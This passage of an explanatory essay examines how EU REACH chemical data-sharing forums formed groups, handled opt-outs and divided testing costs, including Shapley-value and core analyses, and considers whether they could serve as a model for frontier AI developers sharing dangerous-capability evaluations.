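# Chemical data-sharing forums as a model for shared dangerous-capability testing of AI, and the free-rider problem

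## The chemical forums, AI capability tests and the free-rider problem

A substance information exchange forum (SIEF) was a group of companies that made or imported the same chemical in the European Union and had a legal duty to share safety data about it. The forums were part of REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, and operated until 2018. Members were often competitors that needed much the same toxicity studies. Because the studies cost money, each firm had some reason to hope that another would pay.

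Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, seem to face a similar problem. They test their models for abilities that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. The more informative tests take experts and time, and several companies run similar tests. When a test keeps a dangerous model from the public, everyone benefits, including people and companies that paid nothing towards it. The chemical forums could therefore be a template for shared AI testing. The obvious difficulty is that AI companies, unlike the chemical firms, are not selling the same product.

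### What REACH requires

Under the basic rule of REACH, "no data, no market", a company may not make or sell a substance in the EU until it has registered it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The rule applies to any manufacturer or importer that handles at least one tonne of the substance a year, with some exemptions, such as polymers. To register, the company submits a file on the substance's properties, hazards and safe use. The company has to find or produce the data itself rather than rely on a public laboratory to do it.

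The company's file must include more information as the volume of the substance increases. ECHA explains in its *Guidance in a Nutshell Data sharing* (2017) that the company must add a chemical safety assessment from ten tonnes a year. Lawmakers used tonnage as a rough measure of how many people and how much of the environment a substance might reach.

A second principle is "one substance, one registration". Companies with the same substance file one joint submission. The others appoint a lead registrant to submit the shared part, and each of them adds the information specific to its own business.

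The lawmakers gave their reasons for the sharing rules in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), REACH's formal title. They wanted a more efficient system, lower costs and fewer tests on vertebrate animals. If ten importers of the same solvent each tested it on rats, the industry would pay ten times for the same result. REACH therefore permits animal testing only as a last resort, a principle that Stoykova (2025) discusses in *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* alongside the law's broader aim of protecting health and the environment. The sharing rules are also strictest for vertebrate studies. A company that needs one must ask for an existing study, while for other studies it may either ask or repeat the work.

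One of the two main reasons for making chemical firms share data is to reduce animal testing. This has no obvious counterpart in AI, since running a set of biology questions through a second model harms no animal. The remaining reasons for AI developers to share are cost and perhaps the scarcity of people who can design a good test.

### What a forum was

REACH gave later deadlines to companies whose substances were already on the market if they pre-registered, which for most meant sending ECHA a few details between June and December 2008. Everyone who pre-registered the same substance automatically joined the forum for it. A company could not opt out but could choose how active to be, according to HSENI's *REACH Substance Information Exchange Forum (SIEF)*, a leaflet from Northern Ireland's safety regulator. The forum had no legal personality, and CNRS's *Data sharing and joint submission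 of data*, a French guide from 2007, distinguishes it from a consortium. Members had to answer one another's requests, supply existing studies in return for a share of the cost, and arrange for one of them to carry out any test still missing. *On compensation schemes for data sharing within the european REACH legislation* (Béal and Deschamps, 2014) dates the forums' operation from January 2009 to June 2018. The last registration deadline was 31 May 2018.

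HSENI warned companies that these groups could have anywhere from a few members to thousands, but the groups that registered were generally small. ECHA reported that 83% of the substances registered for the 2013 deadline came in through joint submissions, which had one lead registrant and an average of 2.9 members. After the final deadline, a notice from the Irish regulator HSA, *21 551 chemicals on EU market now registered*, gave totals of 13,620 companies and nearly 90,000 registrations for the 21,551 substances, or about four registrations per substance. ECHA had predicted close to that number of registrations but had expected 30,000 substances, as ICIS reported in *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018).

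The average doesn't show the large forums, which may have been the hard ones to run. But a typical registering group had about as few members as there are leading AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers with no connection to the chemical forums, had six members according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the chemical model fails for AI, the number of firms is unlikely to be the reason.

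### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes an evaluation, which is a structured test in one domain, from an assessment, which combines several evaluations with expert judgment about what the results mean for risk.

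The simplest kind of capability test compares a new model with an old one. Suppose a developer wants to know whether it can release a small new model without special safeguards. It picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. Developers commonly use LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research. The developer then gives the same questions, with the same prompting, to the new model and to an older one it has already judged safe to release. Say the old model answers 55% correctly and the new one 41%. If the new model also scores lower on other biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it adds no biological risk beyond what the old one posed, and release it.

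If the new model does as well or better, the developer may have to move on to more expensive work. It can test for a bottleneck, which is a skill, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, that experts believe novices lack and would need to cause serious harm. Or it can simulate more of the threat by having novices attempt a safe imitation of the steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model helped.

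Test scores are easy to misread. A model gets no marks for a question it declines to answer, so testers have to separate what it cannot do from what it has been trained to refuse. Scores also depend on how the questions are worded and how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's best performance. Unless two companies agree on these details beforehand, they can run the same benchmark and get scores that aren't comparable.

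The developers run most such tests on their own models. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have published safety frameworks, which name the capabilities they regard as intolerable without safeguards and describe when they will test for them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also hold results from pre-release tests, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) cautions that passing on detailed findings to institutes in other countries could strain relations with the developers. Under a voluntary agreement of March 2025, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members already tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They have since used the agreement to build evaluation datasets, according to the organisation's *Progress Update*.

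### Who pays, and who can be shut out

Free-riding means benefiting from work that others pay for while contributing less than one's share. For example, one resident of a dark street might give nothing towards a lamp that the neighbours pay for, yet still walk home in its light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two bad outcomes. The lamp may be installed with too few people paying, or everyone may wait for others to pay and it is never installed. In the second case nobody can free-ride, because there is no lamp, but the incentives are the same. The entry also quotes David Hume's example of two neighbours who agree to drain a shared meadow. Each knows that the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand neighbours would never manage it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

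Hold-up is the opposite abuse, in which a seller overcharges or delays buyers because it controls something they need. For example, a baker builds ovens beside the only flour mill in the valley, and the miller then doubles the price of flour. In chemicals, a company is in the baker's position when it has a plant running and a registration deadline coming, and needs a study that only a competitor owns. The competitor may gain more from delaying the company than from overcharging it.

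Both abuses are possible because test data are an excludable public good. Many people can use such a good at once without using it up, but a seller can shut out those who do not pay. A theatre performance is another example, since one more person in an empty seat takes nothing from the rest of the audience, but the theatre can still refuse entry without a ticket. *Data games* (Dehez and Tellone, 2011) classifies data this way in an analysis inspired by REACH.

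The law is mostly what stops companies from using each other's chemical data for free. ECHA publishes the non-confidential parts of registrations online, so a competitor can often read something about a study without paying. To register a chemical, however, a company needs lawful possession of the study or the owner's permission to rely on it, which is usually sold as a letter of access. A company with neither may lose the right to sell the chemical.

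Firms that pay for the data, however, cannot reserve the resulting safety for their own customers. If a study shows that a solvent's vapour damages the liver and factories improve their ventilation, workers breathe safer air even if their employer bought the solvent from a supplier that never paid for the study. According to Béal and Deschamps, the European Commission predicted in its impact studies that REACH would prevent between 2,000 and 4,000 cancer deaths a year.

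So REACH deals with two goods, only one of which firms can withhold, and it uses that one to secure the other. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described the general method, which is to attach a private benefit to taking part in a collective effort, as a trade union does when it offers members cheaper insurance. On this reading, a chemical company pays its share of a toxicity study on a solvent because it wants to keep selling the solvent, and cleaner air follows as a result.

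The drawback of this device is that every refusal to share an existing study is a waste, because letting another company use it costs almost nothing. The recitals show that lawmakers wanted test results to circulate as fast as possible, but also wanted fair compensation for whoever had done the testing. An owner can claim that compensation for 12 years. Most of the detailed rules on sharing and payment are meant to keep access cheap enough to limit hold-up but expensive enough to limit free-riding.

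AI tests resemble chemical studies in that a developer can keep its questions, methods and results to itself, and everyone is protected if a test leads it to hold back or safeguard a dangerous model. But withholding test data only brings in money if others need the data. A chemical company cannot sell its product without data, whereas an AI developer that can release its model without a competitor's test data has little reason to pay for it.

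### Earlier comparisons with AI

A few people have looked to chemicals law for ideas about AI. *AI Model Registries* (2024) lists REACH among the precedents for a national register of AI models, along with American registers for medicines and nuclear material. It focuses on what companies must tell a regulator: who has to register, above what quantity, and with what safety information.

*Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (Dodds, 2020) is a blog post that discusses the forums, though Dodds calls it a thought experiment and not a well-researched proposal. Dodds describes how companies in a forum share data and costs, and suggests that makers of AI systems might register their systems, test them by agreed protocols and split the cost of testing standard models. The post is about well-defined applications, such as facial recognition and self-driving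 cars. It does not discuss tests for weapons or cyberattack capabilities, and no published work appears to apply the forums to those. Any comparison here between a chemical rule and AI testing without a named source is therefore an inference from the two records.

Dodds also cautioned that the approach would suit uses of AI that need similar data, and that there might be few of them. This is the central difficulty for frontier models. A study of acetone's effects on fish holds for acetone from any supplier, provided the impurities are not too different, so one company's study can satisfy another company's legal duty. But a biology benchmark score applies only to the model tested, so if Google tests its newest model, Anthropic still does not know what its own model can do.

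The score also gives companies information about a competitor's product. REACH limits sharing to technical data, chiefly on the intrinsic properties of substances, and registrants must keep their production volumes and market shares private. Technical data is fairly easy to separate from commercial information in chemicals, but an AI model's intrinsic properties are its capabilities, which are what the company sells. The REACH rules were written for firms with the same substance. Whether they can work for firms with different, competing models depends on whether any part of an AI evaluation is common to all the firms, as acetone is to the firms that register it, and whether companies would pay for that part.

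## How strangers were formed into a testing group

Before chemical companies could share a study, they had to find one another and agree that they were selling the same substance. REACH gave them a list of names and a deadline, and left most of the rest to them. This section illustrates the steps with an invented company that imports 300 tonnes of a solvent a year and has never dealt with the solvent's other importers.

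### Finding the other companies

In the second half of 2008 the importer pre-registered its solvent in REACH-IT, ECHA's online system. It entered an identifying number for the substance, its contact details and the registration deadline it expected to meet. Because it imported 300 tonnes a year, that deadline was 31 May 2013. Companies handling at least 1,000 tonnes a year had to register by 30 November 2010, as did companies with smaller amounts of some especially hazardous substances.

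Pre-registering did not commit the importer to registering later. It could stop importing the solvent before the deadline, or let its imports fall below one tonne a year, and never file anything more, according to ECHA's *Guidance on data-sharing* (2016). It still had to share any relevant study it owned if another member asked.

REACH-IT put everyone who had entered the same number on one page, which ECHA called the pre-SIEF. The regulation does not mention this page, but ECHA added it because companies needed somewhere to meet before they knew whether they belonged in the same forum. An importer that wanted to hide its interest in the solvent from competitors could appoint a representative to deal with them.

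The lists were far longer than officials had planned for. The Commission and ECHA had expected 180,000 to 200,000 pre-registrations for 30,000 substances, with an average of five manufacturers or importers per substance (Annys, *REACH implementation status report*). By the deadline they had received more than 2.2 million from 65,655 companies, and half of the submissions arrived in the last three weeks (ECHA, *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline*, 2008). A week later, with more of the backlog processed, the total was 2.6 million (ECHA, *List of pre-registered substances to be published by 1 January*, 2008). By July 2009 the European Commission (2009) was reporting over 2.7 million pre-registrations for more than 146,000 substances, or roughly 18 per substance.

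ECHA attributed most of the excess to companies that submitted every existing substance, and to companies along the same supply chain that each pre-registered a substance as a precaution. In September ECHA (2008) reported that two companies had pre-registered the entire EU inventory of existing chemicals. It left their entries off its interim list and stopped companies from submitting more than 10,000 substances in bulk without prior approval. Companies had good reason to pre-register, because it took little effort and a company that had failed to pre-register a substance it was already selling had to stop selling it until it had submitted a full registration.

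### Agreeing on sameness

The companies on each page had to compare the form, purity and impurities of their products, because a shared number did not prove that they had the same substance. If one supplier's solvent contained a toxic impurity and another's did not, one set of studies might not cover both. According to HSA's *The Clock is Ticking*, a forum was formed once at least two companies agreed that their products were the same. ECHA did not confirm or reject their decision.

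Some groups had to split because one inventory entry covered several distinct substances. HSENI gives plant extracts as an example. Others had to merge because companies had entered the same substance under different names. About 40,000 of the listed substances were not in the old EU inventory, and the duplicates and errors among them made it harder for companies to find their group, according to ECHA's *General Report of the European Chemicals Agency for the Year 2009* (2010). ECHA published a corrected list of around 143,000 substances in March 2009.

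Companies could also share data on substances that were similar but not identical. CONCAWE, an association of oil companies, sorted 571 petroleum substances into 20 categories and prepared a common set of data for each category, as it explains in *Substance Information Exchange Fora (SIEFs) for petroleum substances* (2009). This is a more promising precedent for AI than acetone, because two developers' models could at best belong to the same category.

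### The volunteer and the lead registrant

Somebody then had to write to everyone on the list. ECHA invited a volunteer from each group to act as "SIEF formation facilitator", a role with no basis in the regulation. The volunteer usually worked unpaid, because the members had not yet signed a contract obliging them to pay. Over the years, fewer companies were willing to take the role, according to *Roles Under REACH (Part 4)*, an article in the trade magazine CHEManager written almost eight years after REACH took effect.

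ECHA's *Getting Started in SIEFs* (2009), a fact sheet that followed complaints from industry, explained what members could do about volunteer facilitators who did not answer messages, blocked progress or used the position to make money. Members could ask such a facilitator to step down by a set date. If that failed, they were free to ignore the facilitator and organise themselves on another website, and ECHA advised them to keep a record of what they had done.

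CONCAWE volunteered for 572 substances, covering practically all petroleum substances and sulphur. This made it responsible for contacting 8,205 legal entities with a combined total of almost 57,000 pre-registrations. It wrote to them in March 2009 and sent a reminder at the end of April. The replies covered about 12,500 pre-registrations, and companies confirmed that they meant to register in only about 3,700 cases. CONCAWE treated companies that did not reply as dormant, but any of them could change its mind up to its own deadline.

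Geert Dancet, ECHA's executive director, said in Cosmetics Design's *Industry advised to speed up its REACH preparations* (2009) that most forums had not formed by early spring 2009 because companies were struggling to communicate. ECHA began a publicity campaign in May and asked lead registrants to identify themselves. By the end of the year, 2,176 had done so. Companies later submitted files for 4,300 substances around the 2010 deadline, according to ECHA's *General Report for 2010*. ECHA therefore knew of a lead registrant for about half of these substances eleven months before the deadline.

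Unlike the facilitator, the lead registrant was a legal requirement. The members had to choose one by agreement, so no company could appoint itself. They typically chose the company that produced the most or held the most data, often one with an early deadline. If no company came forward, ECHA suggested the EU manufacturer or importer with the largest capacity but would not appoint it.

Companies that owned data did not always want to manage the joint file. Most of the unpublished data on sulphur belonged to companies outside CONCAWE, since sulphur also comes from natural gas, coke-making and mines. CONCAWE offered to let one of these companies manage the file, but they declined, and CONCAWE prepared it.

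### From old studies to one file

Once the solvent group had a leader, each company searched its own records, and the group listed the studies its members held. The lead registrant, another member or an outside consultant judged the quality of the studies. Each company also worked out which data it needed for its own tonnage. Our importer, at 300 tonnes, needed more than a company importing 20 tonnes and less than one making 5,000.

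The group compared the inventory with the requirements to find what was missing. Members had a month to answer a request for a study. The group could also buy results from "data holders", such as industrial users of the solvent, that did not have to register but were willing to share useful data. If the data did not exist, the group had to consider alternatives to testing, such as estimating a property from the chemical's structure or using results from a similar substance.

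A new test was the last option. For a basic test, the group chose a member to commission the study for everyone who needed it, and ECHA would choose if they could not agree. For the more demanding studies, which REACH requires from 100 tonnes a year, the group had to send ECHA a testing proposal first. HSENI told companies not to start the animal tests in this range until ECHA had agreed. This review let ECHA stop an unnecessary experiment before anyone had paid for it.

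The lead registrant then submitted the joint file, which ECHA recommended doing before the others registered. Each of the others obtained a security token, a code that let it attach its own registration to the joint one in REACH-IT. This short registration gave the company's identity, its uses of the substance, its volumes and any differences in composition, and referred to the lead registrant's file for the studies. If a large producer had submitted that file in 2010, our importer could buy a letter of access, obtain its token and register in time for May 2013 without attending a meeting.

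### What was compulsory

Companies had to join the forum, share studies on vertebrate animals and take part in the joint submission. They did not have to request other studies, but the owner of such a study had to provide it if asked, in return for a share of its cost.

The companies could decide almost everything else, including how active to be. The Directors' Contact Group, in which the Commission, ECHA and industry associations worked on problems with the deadlines, published *Recommendations on sound SIEF management* in 2014. The document sorts members into leading, involved, passive and dormant. Leading members usually owned data and ran the forum. Involved members had no data but joined in decisions, such as which studies to use. Passive members intended to register and mainly wanted a letter of access, and dormant members had not confirmed that they would register.

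The group could also choose its legal form. A small group might rely on emails. In larger groups, the most interested companies often set up a consortium, a subgroup bound by contract, to do the work and sell the other members access to the data. Consortium members still had to share data with forum members outside it. From January 2016, another EU regulation required the companies to have a data-sharing agreement that listed costs item by item, but let them choose its form.

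In ECHA's *Industry consortia are key for the success of REACH*, Harrie Camps of the petrochemicals company SABIC said that forums did not generally work unless some members were willing to form a consortium. Camps described one consortium of 51 members inside a forum of more than 1,000 potential registrants. ECHA published the interviews to encourage other companies, and all three interviewees came from firms with active forums or consortia, so passive members that only received a bill might have been less enthusiastic. But CONCAWE's experience also suggests that a forum created by law would not act until a few companies with a strong interest took over.

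### Opting out

A company could submit some or all of the shared information separately while remaining a member of the forum. The EU's General Court (2019) set out the three permitted grounds in a case that BASF and another company brought against ECHA:

- submitting jointly would be disproportionately costly for the company;
- it would disclose information that the company considers commercially sensitive, and would probably cause it substantial commercial harm;
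- the company disagrees with the lead registrant about which information to submit.

A company that opted out had to explain its reasons in its file, and it could not use the opt-out to avoid sharing animal studies. ECHA warned in 2009 that such a company would pay a higher fee and could expect closer scrutiny. The warning still seems to hold, since ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies that had left joint submissions were among the main targets of ECHA's checks in 2025.

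Companies often filed alone to save money. Running a consortium sometimes cost more than the studies themselves, according to CHEManager, and companies with small volumes increasingly found it cheaper to file separately. This left ECHA with several files to examine for one substance. In June 2016 it changed REACH-IT so that companies could no longer open a separate registration for a substance that already had one. Even a company that wanted to submit all of its own data had to do so within the existing registration.

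This gave the first registrant an advantage that the regulation had not intended, because a company opting out needed a token that the lead registrant controlled. In the BASF case, a Swedish company called Sustainability Support Services wanted to submit its own data on two optical brighteners, which are chemicals used in paper-making. The lead registrants asked it to contribute to the costs of the joint file, but the two sides could not agree. At that time, ECHA gave such a company a token only after it had shown that it had made every effort to reach an agreement. ECHA's Board of Appeal rejected that practice in a similar case in March 2018, and the agency now issues a token automatically to any company that declares a complete opt-out.

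An AI version of these rules would probably need some exception for trade secrets. But developers sell their models' capabilities, so they could claim the exception for most evaluation results, which would leave little to share.

### How large the groups were

The largest forums on record had about 4,000 participants. Camps said the forums for SABIC's substances ranged from 100 participants to between 3,000 and 4,000. AkzoNobel, a Dutch producer of salt and chlorine, gave nearly the same figures for the 20 or so forums it belonged to. The forum for hydrogen peroxide had roughly 1,000 pre-registrants.

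Most of these companies never registered. *SIEF activities* (Bornstein, 2013) reports that the petroleum forums still had over 50,000 pre-registrations in 2013 but only about 4,500 active registrations, although CONCAWE expected companies to register hundreds more petroleum substances by 2018. ECHA and industry associations had already estimated in 2009 that 80% to 90% of pre-registrations would not lead to registrations.

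ECHA's *Registration Statistics*, with data up to 27 October 2017, counts 50,500 registrations in joint submissions for 9,497 substances, or about five each. Officials had predicted five companies per substance, which was nearly right for registration, though badly wrong for pre-registration. The average number of registrations per substance fell as later deadlines covered smaller volumes. Companies submitted about six files per substance around the 2010 deadline, but for the 2018 deadline they completed 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances, about three each, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018).

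A few substances had hundreds of registrants. By October 2017, ethanol had 507 and calcium dihydroxide (slaked lime) had 486. These counts overstate the number of independent companies, because each legal entity had to register separately and a large corporation may own many. CONCAWE's members, for example, had pre-registered through 223 legal entities but used only 40 email addresses.

Hundreds of firms shared the bill for ethanol and for lime, but only a few did for the typical substance. The leading AI developers are also few, and they already know one another, so they could form a group without pre-registration lists, volunteer facilitators or months of unanswered emails. They would still have to agree on which tests could serve them all and who should lead.

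### Registering first and selling access later

Under REACH, companies were meant to form a group, pool their data, fill the gaps and then register. For many smaller-volume substances without a 2010 deadline, a company that could meet all the data requirements by itself instead registered alone and then offered letters of access to the others on the list. CHEManager notes that this was not the intention of the regulation or ECHA, but that it often kept costs low for everyone involved.

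The savings came from not having to survey hundreds of dormant members, negotiate a consortium agreement or vote on each study. But the later companies had less influence over which studies went into the file. They could accept the first company's choices, bargain with it or opt out.

The shortcut also caused trouble when a later company needed more data than the first. Suppose the first company had registered the substance only as an intermediate (a chemical that a factory turns into something else), which requires less information. A newcomer that wanted to sell it for general use would need further studies. The first company could update its file, but the two then had to agree on who would pay for the extra work. Or the first company could hand over the lead, and might want compensation for the work it had already done. The newcomer could also prepare its own file, either by opting out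 or by leading a separate group for full registrations.

For AI testing, the reversed order looks easier to copy than the official one. One developer, or an outside laboratory, could build a good test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks and license it to the others before every company had agreed on a plan. But the others would have to trust a test that a competitor might have designed around its own model's strengths. Chemical companies had less reason to worry about this, since a rat study of a solvent does not favour the supplier that commissioned it.

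### Joining since 2018

The forums ended with the last deadline, but new companies still enter the market. These companies now go through an inquiry, which REACH included from the start for new substances and for companies that had not pre-registered. ECHA expected several hundred inquiries in 2009 and received 1,023. ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022) confirms that the same rules have applied to all substances since 31 December 2019.

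A newcomer tells ECHA what its substance is and what information it needs. ECHA assesses the substance's identity, which it had left to the companies in the forums, and looks for earlier registrations. If it finds any, it puts the newcomer and the existing registrants in touch. The two sides still have to agree that the existing data fit the newcomer's product. They then negotiate over the studies and access to the joint submission. If nobody has registered the substance, the newcomer can register alone, but has to form a joint submission when a second company arrives.

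Some of the data is now free, because owners can claim compensation for only 12 years. After that, ECHA gives newcomers copies of the relevant study summaries. Summaries from files for the 2010 deadline have been available this way since 2022, and those for the 2013 deadline since 2025. A company that wants to enter the market for a high-volume solvent today may therefore owe the incumbents only for later updates.

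In other respects, a newcomer is worse off than the companies of 2008, which could keep selling while they negotiated. It has to register before its volume reaches one tonne a year, and ECHA told first-time importers in this position to wait at least three weeks after submitting their registration file before they started importing. Each month of negotiation delays its sales by another month, and the companies it is negotiating with would lose customers to it.

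## How the testing bill was divided

REACH required companies to share the cost of their data in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way but did not specify how. In October 2014, the Directors' Contact Group offered voluntary advice in *Fair, transparent and non-discriminatory cost sharing in SIEFs*. The group considered it unfair in normal circumstances to charge the same fee for every tonnage band, and said the price of data should not depend on haggling. But it left refunds optional.

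Fifteen months later, binding rules replaced most of this advice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) acknowledges that data sharing had been "falling short of expectations" at the 2010 and 2013 deadlines, and that small and medium-sized companies had suffered most.

### What the 2016 regulation requires

The companies' agreement must list every item of data with its cost and explain which legal requirement each item meets. It must also list and justify administrative costs, such as managing the joint submission. Without this, a small importer billed 50,000 euros cannot tell whether it is paying for rat studies or for a consortium's meetings. Administration can be a large part of the total. In the sample breakdown in ECHA's 2017 factsheet *Typical cost elements in data sharing*, one study costs 1,000 euros plus 70 euros of administration, and general communication within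 the forum costs another 1,000 euros.

A company pays only for data that it has to submit. This applies to administrative costs too, so a small importer should not pay for meetings about tests that only large producers need. ECHA's guidance gives an invented example of ten companies with a joint file that cost 1,430,000 euros. There, a letter of access costs 251,300 euros for companies above 1,000 tonnes a year, 50,800 for those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and 10,550 for those below 100. At those prices, the importer with 300 tonnes of solvent would pay 50,800 euros.

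Equal shares within a tonnage band can still be a financial burden for its smaller members, since a producer of 1,100 tonnes needs the same data as a producer of 100,000. ECHA lets companies weight the shares by volume instead, but warns that narrow volume bands could reveal how much a competitor makes.

The agreement must also contain a cost-sharing model that applies to every registrant, including companies that join years later. In choosing the model, the companies have to consider how many others are likely to register. They must also decide how to split the bill if the authorities examine the substance more closely and order further tests. A company that has stopped making the substance may still owe a share. The existing registrants should not charge a newcomer for the work of establishing that its substance is the same as theirs. They also may not raise the price merely because the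 newcomer joined late, a practice that companies had already disputed before ECHA.

If the companies cannot agree on a cost-sharing model, each pays an equal share of the costs required for its own participation. This limits what a study's owner can gain by rejecting every proposal, although the owner can still dispute the study's value.

The companies must record their costs and any payments from new registrants each year. They must keep these records for at least 12 years after the latest submission of a study, which fits the period in which the study's owner can claim compensation. Any party to the agreement can see the records free of charge.

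Companies with agreements from before 2016 could waive the itemised list and the refunds if they all consented. But the waiver does not bind a newcomer that hasn't signed it. If the newcomer asks for a breakdown, the earlier registrants must prove the cost of the older studies it requests. For their other old expenses, they only have to make every effort to reconstruct the figures.

### Putting a value on a study

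These rules are harder to apply when nobody knows what a study cost, which is often the case. A company may have tested its solvent in its own laboratory in 1985 and kept no invoice. ECHA accepts either historical cost, which is what the owner spent, or replacement cost, which is an estimate of what the study would cost now. In 2014, the Directors' Contact Group described replacement cost as the most common approach.

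The choice between historical and replacement cost can matter more than the formula for dividing the bill. Suppose a study cost 100,000 euros in 1995 and would cost 200,000 today, and four companies need it, one of which owns it. At historical cost, the owner collects 25,000 euros from each of the other three, or 75,000 in all. At replacement cost, it collects 50,000 from each, or 150,000 in all, which is more than it spent. Some of the difference is inflation, but the rest looks like profit, and ECHA says data sharing is not meant to produce any.

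ECHA's guidance illustrates a valuation with two invented studies of the same property. It values the newer study, from 2001, at 173,350 euros, made up of 135,000 for the testing, 13,500 for chemical analyses, 10,000 for administration and a risk premium of 14,850. For the older study, from 1984, it starts with the same 135,000 euros but deducts 15,000 because the laboratory did not follow good laboratory practice, a formal quality standard, and 5,000 because the report omits details such as the age of the animals. It then makes somewhat smaller additions than for the newer study, which brings the total to 147,280 euros.

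The risk premium rewards the study's owner for paying for the test before anyone knew whether it would work. According to ECHA, a premium is never explicitly required, and a buyer can challenge both the premium and its size. A registrant that bought a finished study should not charge one, because it took no risk.

### How refunds work

Suppose three companies need a study that costs 300,000 euros, and each pays 100,000. If a fourth company later registers and needs the same study, it pays an equal share of 75,000 euros, and the first three get 25,000 back each. If a fifth company joins, it pays 60,000 euros, and the other four get 15,000 back each.

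The refunds soon become very small. The hundredth company would pay 3,000 euros, and each of the other 99 would receive about 30 euros, which might not cover the cost of sending it. The European Commission therefore lets companies take account of refunds that would cost more to pay than they are worth. Companies can also agree to settle up periodically instead of each time a new one joins.

A longer example in ECHA's guidance shows how slow this can be. Twenty companies in the highest tonnage band register in 2010 and pay 50,000 euros each for a file that costs 1,000,000 euros. Two more join in 2012 at the same price. Three companies from the band below join before the 2013 deadline and pay half price, 25,000 euros each. ECHA has also checked the file and demanded more data, which cost 80,000 euros. By the final deadline in 2018, the group has collected 1,175,000 euros and spent 1,080,000.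 It keeps 10,000 in reserve and returns 85,000. The large companies get 3,617 euros each and the smaller ones get half of that.

The first twenty companies had therefore waited eight years for about 7% of their money. They had also carried the risk that few others would join, which gave companies some reason to wait for others to go first.

### The data game

The law does not specify a formula, and economists have tried to work out a fair one. In 2008, after a consultant told them about the chemical industry's problem, Dehez and Tellone built a model they called a data game. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies how people who gain by working together might divide the gain or the cost.

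The model applies to data that already exist. Each item has a replacement cost and belongs to one or more firms. For any group of firms, the model calculates the cost of replacing the items that no firm in the group owns. A firm with no data would have to replace every item, while the forum as a whole would have to replace none, since its members already own them all. The firms therefore have no bill to divide. Instead, some firms pay others, and the payments add up to zero.

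Khmelnitskaya and Driessen (2017), in *A Comment on Dehez and Tellone*, showed that the data game is mathematically the same as part of an earlier model of how libraries share costs. That model was built to study a group of Catalan university libraries that subscribed to journals together.

An example from Dehez and Tellone has four firms and four items of data, which cost 6, 4, 10 and 12 to replace (in thousands of euros, say). Firm 1 owns nothing. Firm 2 owns the first item, and firm 3 owns the first and second. Firm 4 owns the third and fourth. The complete set would cost 32 to replace. The two best-known ways of dividing costs in such games, the Shapley value and the nucleolus, give different payments:

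| Firm | Items owned | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Pays 8 | Pays 6.5 |
| 2 | First | Pays 5 | Pays 6.5 |
| 3 | First and second | Pays 1 | Pays 2.5 |
| 4 | Third and fourth | Receives 14 | Receives 15.5 |

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution in 1953. In it, the firms enter an imaginary room one at a time, in random order. The first item costs 6. If the first firm to enter doesn't own the item, it pays 6, because it would have to replace the item. The first owner to enter after that receives 6, because the firms already in the room no longer need to replace the item. If an owner enters first, nobody pays anything. The Shapley value is each firm's average payment over all the possible orders.

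Firm 1 enters first in a quarter of the orders, so it pays a quarter of 6, or 1.5, for this item. Firm 4, which doesn't own it either, also pays 1.5. Firms 2 and 3 own it and receive 1.5 each. Repeating this for the other three items and adding the results gives the payments in the table.

Dehez and Tellone show that the whole calculation reduces to a short formula. If there are n firms, and item k costs c_k to replace and has o_k owners, then:

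**Firm i pays: (the sum of c_k/n over all items) − (the sum of c_k/o_k over the items that firm i owns).**

A firm with a negative result receives money. *Balanced collective contributions, the equal allocation of non-separable costs* (Béal, Deschamps and Solal, 2014) describes the formula as a communal fund. Every firm pays in an equal share of the cost of all the data, and the fund then pays out the cost of each item to its owners in equal parts. In the example, each firm pays in 8. Firm 3 gets back 3 for its half of the first item and 4 for the second, so it pays 1 overall. Firm 4 gets back 22, so it receives 14 overall.

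ECHA's guidance gives the same result for a study with a single owner. In one of its examples, seven companies need a study worth 210,000 euros that one of them owns. The other six each pay the owner 30,000. The owner in effect pays 30,000 too, because it receives 180,000 for a study worth 210,000.

### The core and the nucleolus

The core is the set of all divisions to which no group of firms would object. A group objects if its members could do better by leaving the other firms out, which means that they pay more in total than it would cost them to replace their missing data by themselves. The Shapley value is calculated without checking for such objections.

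Under the core, if two firms each own an item, neither is paid for it. The other firms have no reason to pay one owner, because they could leave that owner out and still have the item through the second. The same argument applies to the second owner.

Béal and Deschamps explain this as a price war. One owner offers its study for 30,000 euros, and the other asks for 29,000, since selling another copy costs it nothing. Each has a reason to undercut the other as long as the price is above zero. Béal and Deschamps add that owners who agreed on a price would break EU competition law.

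Taken together, the Shapley payments in the table are in the core, even though firms 2 and 3 earn something from the item they both own. Whether payments are in the core depends only on each group's total, and the two items that only firm 4 owns are valuable enough that no group has reason to object.

The conflict appears in another of Dehez and Tellone's examples, which has the same four costs but different owners. Firm 1 still has nothing and firm 2 still has the first item, but firm 3 now has the first three and firm 4 has all four. Under the Shapley value, firm 1 pays 8 and firm 2 pays 6, while firm 3 receives 1 and firm 4 receives 13. Firms 1, 2 and 4 together pay 1 more than they receive. They would be better off without firm 3, because firm 4 could supply everything they need.

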